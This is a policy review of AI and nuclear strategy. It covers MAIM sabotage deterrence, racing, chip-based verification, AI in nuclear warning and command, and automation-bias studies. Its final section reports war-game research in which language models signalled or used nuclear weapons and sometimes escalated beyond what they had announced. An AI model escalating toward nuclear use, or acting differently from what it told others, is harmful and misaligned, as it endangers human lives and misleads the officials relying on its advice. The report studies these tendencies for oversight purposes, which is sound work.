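*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it, that intelligence agencies can discover such a project, and that states can disable it. A state might begin by recruiting insiders to corrupt the training data, or by hacking the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. If this failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

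The proposal also depends on states being unable to protect their projects from sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. If all governments understand that their projects are vulnerable, none has much reason to start one.

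Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in this position but will have to work to keep it stable. They want governments to explain in advance which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their facilities. They model the last proposal on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to retaliation.

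### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on what should trigger sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI advances in small steps, each perhaps too small to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, is a usable red line, and that a line needn't be precise to deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that imprecise lines deter, since rivals have other reasons to leave the grid alone in peacetime. A recursion is a clearer line than "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches capable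 people at every kind of mental work). But automation is also a matter of degree, and a laboratory could keep a few people approving experiments so that its research never counted as fully autonomous.

Rivals would also have to see the line being crossed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes an earlier proposal to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. It assumed that outsiders could watch for a certain level of progress and intervene before anyone built smarter-than-human AI. Wildeford and Delaney think developers might hide data centres or spread the work over many sites. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months to years, that leading projects need huge data centres that give off a lot of heat, and that lax security at most AI companies makes spying easy. Heat can reveal a data centre,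 but not whether its computers are serving customers or being used to design more advanced AI, so rivals would rely heavily on spies.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) fear that such uncertainty would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the danger comes from poor visibility, but a doctrine of attacking on uncertain evidence also makes the consequences of mistakes larger.

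Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat may not deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. If success is worth 100 and saboteurs stop four projects in five, trying is still worth 20 on average, and a state would try if the project cost less than that. Deterrence would need a penalty beyond the loss of the project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would help even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, though the comparison with mutual assured destruction suggests a stronger effect.

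The risk of escalation is harder to answer. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The threat that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the power grid could therefore also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If companies learned to stop hackers and insiders, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that better cyberattack tools would make missiles unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, without MAIM, a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war.

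The likeness to nuclear deterrence is also weak. Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able to disable the other's project first. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of the difference. They say MAIM is a form of preemption, so it needs neither a surviving force to retaliate with nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. They add that it only has to work for some years, until states can build something more stable. But with this reply they also give up most of the support that the Cold War record could lend to the idea. By restricting missile defence, the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed while the weapons that guaranteed retaliation stayed safe. A data centre running a decisive military AI would itself be an exposed weapon, which is the condition that worried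 Schelling.

### Whether winning the race would bring security

Supporters of racing think the safest position is first place. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. That year a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs for the state making the choice:

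| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

A state gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does, though both states would do better if both held back than if both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance and rivals could steal the leader's models.

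Even with these changes, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that restraint by one state makes restraint by the other more likely. They intend the numbers only as a ranking. But if the numbers are taken literally and racing is certain to provoke the rival, holding back is better when it gives more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will hold back too. They argued in 2025 that no true race had begun, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved between countries. Official language suggests otherwise. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy says that AI "will decide the future", and China's latest five-year plan promises "extraordinary measures".

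Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race would raise the danger of nuclear war. It would leave less time to calm crises and negotiate limits, and it would speed up work on autonomous weapons, which could attack command posts or launchers without clearly crossing a nuclear threshold. Better intelligence, or just a rumour of it, could push states to put their forces on higher alert. A decisive lead might make the winner secure afterwards, but its rivals would see the lead coming, and the commitment problem is most severe before the lead is established.

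Fear of a shared disaster may not stop the race. Tan models two states deciding when to deploy advanced AI that could ruin both. A state that deploys first expects some share of the prize, and a state that waits expects almost none. Each state faces the same expected loss from ruin whether it deploys or waits, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster doesn't affect its choice. This holds only if waiting leaves the total risk unchanged. If one state's restraint cut the probability of ruin from 20% to 10%, and ruin meant a loss of 1,000, that state's expected loss would fall by 100, which could easily outweigh a modest prize. Lisa Abraham and colleagues at RAND found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their model covers the choice before a race begins and his covers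 a race already under way.

### Time for agreements, and what they would need

Perry World House is more hopeful about timing, because armed forces gain from a technology only once they have built it into their training, doctrine and routines, which takes much longer than inventing it. Agreements reached now would therefore govern military uses that will still be changing for years. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly compares the contest to a marathon to spread AI through a country, rather than the sprint to AGI that is commonly assumed.

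The argument is strongest for uses that need new equipment and retrained crews, and weaker for hacking, where better software can be useful almost at once. Armed forces can also adopt some tools quickly. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, with AI helping to analyse and assign them. A government that expects its rival's AI to speed up everything else may also not trust slow bureaucracies to protect it.

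Mazarr would start with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the reverse of MAIM. He accepts that the two trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would also have each side disperse, defend and harden its AI facilities until an attack no longer looked worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race. Hardening data centres conflicts with MAIM, under which it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. It should be reassuring if progress is gradual, because it removes the temptation to attack, but if one state could leap far ahead, hardening would protect the project its rivals most feared.

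Verifiable limits could relieve that fear by showing each side what the other is doing. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" describes AI chips with an added processor that could prove how the chip has been used or restrict what it does next. Rival states would first have to trust the design. People have long suspected that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, and China would worry about a similar hidden flaw. One solution is to put two processors on each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

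Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, track the finished chips and account for older ones without the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 altered devices, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one, but with 100 the chance would be under 10%. Random checks are therefore better at catching a secret effort to train a large model, which takes many chips, than at catching the theft of a finished model, which might take a single compromised device. Aarne and Petrie would add other tests and rely on intelligence agencies to look for cheats.

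Detection helps only if others can respond in time. If inspectors need two months to confirm a violation and governments need three more to stop it, they can stop a cheat who needs a year to gain a decisive lead, but not one who needs four months. Tan therefore expects verification to slow a race during development but to cause instability near the end, when a state might break out. He proposes that the winner share the prize, which would make coming second less frightening. But a dominant state could refuse to share, so the arrangement would have to give the others some control over the technology before anyone won. Penalties are the least developed part of these plans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest starting with severe economic sanctions.

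## AI in nuclear warning and command

Governments that fear a surprise attack want to detect it early and respond quickly. To do so, they rely on nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends out orders. AI could influence that decision even if it has no authority to launch weapons, because leaders act on warnings, analysis and advice that software may have shaped.

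### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles some minutes later. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American systems already do part of this work automatically and leave operators to interpret the results. Machine learning could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is failing. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The error rates of warning systems in service are secret. China is also adding warning radars and satellites, but Su, Wan and colleagues wrote in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that they knew of no direct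 link between AI and that work.

Officers then have to judge whether a launch the sensors have detected is a test, a satellite on its way to orbit or an attack. In 1995 Russian officers briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile. AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, and this year the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would look for connections between these sources. Agahi warns that such software may lack the political and military context needed to tell a threat from a harmless launch. Outsiders don't know how much of the intelligence that reaches nuclear commanders has already been processed by AI.

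Next, staff prepare options for the leader. AI could draft these, estimate their consequences and revise them as the situation changes. Its success in conventional war gives armed forces a strong incentive to use it this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System to analyse images and other data, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Nuclear operations are changing more slowly. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. How far nuclear planners use the same tools as the rest of the military is secret.

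In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a "human in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. As written, this covers warning and advice as well as the order itself. No nuclear-armed state says it has given AI the decision to launch.

Machines already do much of the work that follows a leader's decision. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a person had to activate the American Emergency Action Message, but equipment then delivered the order automatically to commanders in the field. After the decision, AI's main use may be to protect the network from hackers, a nuclear application that Scharre and Depp say is still being worked on. Governments keep the design of these networks secret and define them differently. Su and colleagues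 found that the Chinese term refers mainly to software, while the American term covers all the infrastructure for planning, deciding and directing forces.

### How far to believe an alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, showed an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

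Petrov was right, but general suspicion of machines is a poor rule for warning officers. How far they should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose a real attack occurs in one of every million warning periods. Suppose also that the system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 periods without an attack. A million periods would produce about ten false alarms and one real one, so only about 9% of alarms would be real, even though the system seems almost perfect.

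If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand, a million such periods would contain about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 999 of them and give only about ten false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Because the equipment is the same in both cases, an officer who wrongly believes war is imminent will feel 99% sure of an alarm that has a 9% chance of being real. Wrongly believing all is calm may lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. Petrov could easily have made the first mistake, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with Washington were very tense.

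AI could cause many officers to make the same error at once. If software that scans news and intelligence for signs of war treated a false report as true, everyone who relied on it would overestimate the danger and treat the next alarm as almost certainly real. The software might also count the same evidence twice, for example if troop movements raised both its estimate of the danger and the score it gives to a suspected launch.

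A second sensor helps a great deal if its faults are independent of the first sensor's. If a satellite alarm has a 9% chance of being right, confirmation by a radar with the same error rates raises that chance above 99.9%. But if the radar repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance only to about 50%. Using one AI model to analyse both sets of data could create a shared fault of this kind.

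It is also hard to measure how often a warning system is wrong. To be 95% confident that it gives fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 ten-minute periods, testers would need about 300,000 periods without any. That would take nearly six years, and the developers couldn't change the software in the meantime. Testing whether the system would detect an attack is harder, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which Horowitz says increases the risk of a hidden flaw.

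### Automation bias

Petrov overruled his equipment, but other officers might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both errors have killed people. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft that their automated systems had misidentified, killing three airmen. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

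*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did this ten times, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

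Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. The chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer was sometimes right. The figure for the most knowledgeable and experienced also rests on relatively few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale of AI knowledge and experience from 0 to 1.

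Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was well tested, which is sensible.

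Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials. This figure is doubtful because, if the AI was right in about half of the trials, participants would have rejected its correct advice about 90% of the time. The count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but can't prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the practice task, though the 8% and 18% estimates adjust for this. The task was also much easier than judging a missile alarm, because participants could check the advice against the picture. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, such as failing to act because a machine gave no alert, which is how an officer might miss a real attack. The results are a good reason to train operators,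 but even the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

A person is "in the loop" if a system can't act without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the system acts unless someone stops it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls keeping a person in the loop necessary but insufficient.

One reason is lack of time. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan had an interest in stressing the danger, but a supersonic missile fired across a shared border leaves a few minutes at most. Someone who has to approve a response in that time can do little but trust what the screen shows.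 Missiles take longer to fly between the United States and Russia, but detecting them, assessing the threat and sending an order could still leave a president with only about ten minutes to decide.

The other reason is that the person may have no independent way to check the advice. In the peacetime example, if an officer reviews every alarm and catches nine in ten false ones by using evidence that the software lacks, an alarm that passes this review has about a 50% chance of being real, up from 9%. An officer who sees only the software's summary adds almost nothing, even though a human is still in the loop. Machine learning makes checking harder because it is often difficult to find out why a model reached its conclusion. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cyber governance cited by Su and colleagues, expects this opacity to raise doubts about a system's decisions in an emergency.

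The same problem affects advice. A president who picks one of three options drafted by AI still makes the decision, but the list may omit better options, such as calling the other side's leader. Kimball fears that options generated by algorithms will leave out creative solutions. Language models have also sometimes chosen escalation in war games. The strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people during this year's war with Iran, was conventional, but Agahi sees it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

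The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state. These are regular, independent and comprehensive checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. An American commission carried out one in the early 1990s. Reviewers used to assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but neither assumption is safe with AI. Reviewers would also have to trace where AI enters the warning and command chain, including through intelligence reports written outside the nuclear forces. Such a review could find that an officer sees only the software's summary, a problem that a rule about launch authority would not address.

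### How AI could improve warning

People make mistakes too, especially when they are tired or frightened, and keeping AI out of warning systems would not give them more time. Software that cut false alarms to a tenth would be as valuable as the careful officer in the example above. Detecting every real attack would barely change how much officers should trust an alarm, because almost all of the doubt comes from false alarms. With fewer false alarms, however, each one that remained would be harder to dismiss, because a larger share of alarms would be real.

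Checking warning equipment for faults is one of the most promising uses of AI in nuclear warning. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show a Soviet missile attack. Agahi notes that AI could recognise unusual readings from malfunctioning sensors. Developers could train such software on years of ordinary sensor data, so the lack of recorded nuclear attacks would matter much less.

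Horowitz argues that faster detection could also give leaders more time to decide. If software recognised a launch two minutes sooner, a president with eight minutes to decide would have ten. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower deliberation, he thinks the extra time would allow more deliberation. On this view, too little trust in AI is also dangerous, since officers might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false.

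But a government could use the time saved to adopt a riskier plan. Su and colleagues point out that launch on warning depends on credible and highly effective early-warning systems. With faster detection, a state that used to wait for warheads to land might plan to fire before they did. Its leader would then have to decide on weaker evidence than before. AI that checks alarms is therefore a safer investment than AI that speeds up the response.

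### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union went furthest towards automating the decision to launch, with a system called Perimeter. Accounts of it differ, and some writers doubt that it was ever fully in service. In most versions, the system checked for signs of a nuclear attack and then tried to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to local commanders, so people would still have taken part in the final decision. Rockets carrying radio transmitters would broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

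Such a system could make a crisis safer, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But it could also cause a catastrophe if false signs of an attack coincided with a breakdown in communications. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have nevertheless argued that the United States needs its own version.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine a more aggressive use of automation, which is to back threats to use nuclear weapons first. Such threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be close to suicide. A leader could make them more credible by handing the decision to a computer, which would launch whether or not this was still in the state's interest.

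Researchers tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective, using more than 100 serving British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. All of them read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while the others read that people controlled the weapons. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat when it was automated. MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, but they were nine percentage points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

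Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less certain about a computer they couldn't bargain with, and that this uncertainty made some of them more cautious. The nine-point gap could also easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 50 MPs. The result for the public is much firmer because each group had roughly 500 people. The scenario also presented the system's existence as a fact. A real government would have to persuade its opponent that the system existed without revealing its software, and the opponent would suspect a bluff.

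A threat could work even if NATO governments doubted it. Suppose they valued Estonia's freedom at 50 units and expected to lose 1,000 units in a nuclear attack. They would back down once they put the chance of an attack above 5%, so automation that raised their estimate from 4% to 6% would be enough to change their decision.

But the state making the threat would also risk its own destruction. If its system checked for an intervention every ten minutes and gave a false alarm once in 100,000 checks, there would be about a 4% chance of a mistaken nuclear launch during a 30-day crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to reject such a system, but think a leader losing a war might take the risk.

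Horowitz links a secure second strike to caution about AI, which may help explain which states would automate. A state confident in its second strike gains little from an automatic response and would accept new ways to fail. In 2016 the American general in charge of nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew in the new B-21, especially because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, and North Korea or Pakistan might be even more tempted. These few examples fit the argument but can't establish it, and Horowitz himself calls it an empirical question.

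The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, so a large arsenal is evidently not enough to keep a state from turning to automation. Soviet leaders feared that an attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. A state therefore also needs confidence that its command system will survive, and protecting command posts and communications could reduce the temptation to automate. By the same reasoning, AI that makes a rival's submarines or command posts easier to attack could push that rival towards automation.

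### Promises of human control

France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices to the 2022 review conference of the NPT. In September 2024 the same three states and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a document from an international summit on military AI that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Two months later in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this agreement a valuable first step. The agreement is a political statement with no definitions or inspections. Russia joined none of these commitments, though Su and colleagues report a broad consensus among Russian experts that people should remain central to nuclear decisions.

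The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control, at its 2025 session. The resolution is a recommendation and doesn't bind member states.

The summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 was a chance to add Russia to the understanding between China and the United States, but the resulting declaration does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points. The first three concern UN reform, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court. The fourth states that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the five nuclear powers recognised under the NPT had affirmed the same statement in January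 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The promised dialogue could matter more than the repeated statement. The Arms Control Association dates the last Chinese–American arms-control meeting to November 2023, and the three governments could use new talks to agree on what human control means.

What counts as human control over a nuclear launch is still an open question. The Soviet Perimeter system might qualify, since officers would have taken part in the launch. So might a president's approval of an AI recommendation after 30 seconds. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because the satellites used to count silos can't inspect software. Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding ban on automated launch, written into each country's own law, because breaking a formal promise has worse consequences than breaking an informal one. Horowitz also suggests an agreement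 to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

Kimball proposes regular reports on the use of AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. He also wants states to abandon plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This last change would help the person in the loop most, because they could wait to see whether any warheads landed. States that depend on missiles in silos would find it hardest to accept, because the missiles could be destroyed while they waited.

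## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An AI system's tendencies will partly shape the advice it gives officials in a crisis. To study these tendencies, researchers put language models, the software behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries or ask them to advise real ones. The models control no weapons. They only write which action they would take, and the researchers count how often it involves nuclear weapons.

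The researcher writes a prompt describing the country, its leader, its forces, the crisis and the permitted actions. The list of actions is usually based on the idea of an escalation ladder, which the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in 1965 with 44 rungs, from minor disputes to all-out nuclear war. In some tests, the model makes a single choice. In longer games, a program works out the result of both sides' choices and sends each model an updated prompt. The model's only record of earlier turns is what the program includes in that prompt.

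Researchers can score escalation by the highest level a model reaches in a game or by the share of its choices that are nuclear, and the two measures can give very different results. For example, a model that uses one nuclear weapon in each 20-turn game uses them in 100% of its games but 5% of its turns.

The first prominent studies appeared in 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run fictional nations. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a US–China war game that had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

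### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) at King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once. The two states in the games, Alpha and Beta, resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. Alpha had more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta had the larger army.

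On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. Each could see what the other had announced and done over the previous five turns, and the program kept a longer record of major deceptions. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

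The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In every game, at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, and in 95% of games both sides did. At least one side also reached the level Payne calls tactical use, which starts with a nuclear strike on a military target, in 95% of games. At least one side threatened the other's cities in 76% of games, and all-out attacks happened three times.

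Press accounts easily confused two of these figures because both are 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% for both threats and tactical use. AI Frontiers wrote that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an internet forum, points out that no model chose tactical use or higher in more than about 11% of its actions.

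The 95% figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, even as a share of games. Payne's count of tactical use includes every higher rung on the escalation ladder, and two of those rungs are threats against cities. He reports three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

Accidents also raised the totals. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three rungs higher. These accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other, so it never deliberately chose an all-out attack, despite the 14% in the table. The forum critique objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne counted them as the model's behaviour, which is a sound objection to the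 totals. With a 10% accident rate, a model that chose ten nuclear-level actions would have a 65% chance of at least one accident.

Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Chance alone would rarely produce such a contrast. But the deadline scenarios also had different plots, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. In one scenario, the models were told that defeat would mean the end of their government. In another, they were told that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out attack, on the fourth turn of that scenario.

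No model made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. The models therefore did sometimes de-escalate, but only by using less force. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident.

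These models behaved more deliberately than the erratic ones Rivera and colleagues observed. On the lower rungs, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but from a nuclear test explosion to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Some of this coherence may come from Payne's design, which made the models write an assessment and a forecast before acting. However, the models were no better at deterring each other. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

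### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, uses single questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate, 25 about whether to build nuclear weapons, 25 about how strongly to oppose another state's nuclear programme, and 25 about whether to cooperate with arms control.

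Jensen and colleagues put different real countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences to some versions, for example saying that the state's survival was at stake. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. There are no right answers, so the score is the share of responses that chose each option, with every scenario counting equally.

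In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, in 58%.

The models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers, showing more restraint on this than on any other question. When asked about another state's programme, they mostly preferred a middle level of intervention, and Claude recommended no intervention in 48% of its answers. Their answers differed on arms control, where GPT-5.2 favoured cooperation in 56% of its answers and GLM refused it in 72%.

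That refusal rate is hard to interpret because the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few arms-control prompts with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Some refusals in the main test may therefore have been objections to the terms rather than to arms control.

The country being advised also made a large difference. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the states' different forces and doctrines rather than bias. The added sentences had less effect, raising the rate by at most eight percentage points.

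Many answers changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### From a game to a real crisis

How often a model chooses nuclear use can depend on the test. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a third experiment, which also included GPT-5.2. In this game, only one side had nuclear weapons, launching them won immediately, and the other side couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers. Neither figure measures a general willingness to start a nuclear war.

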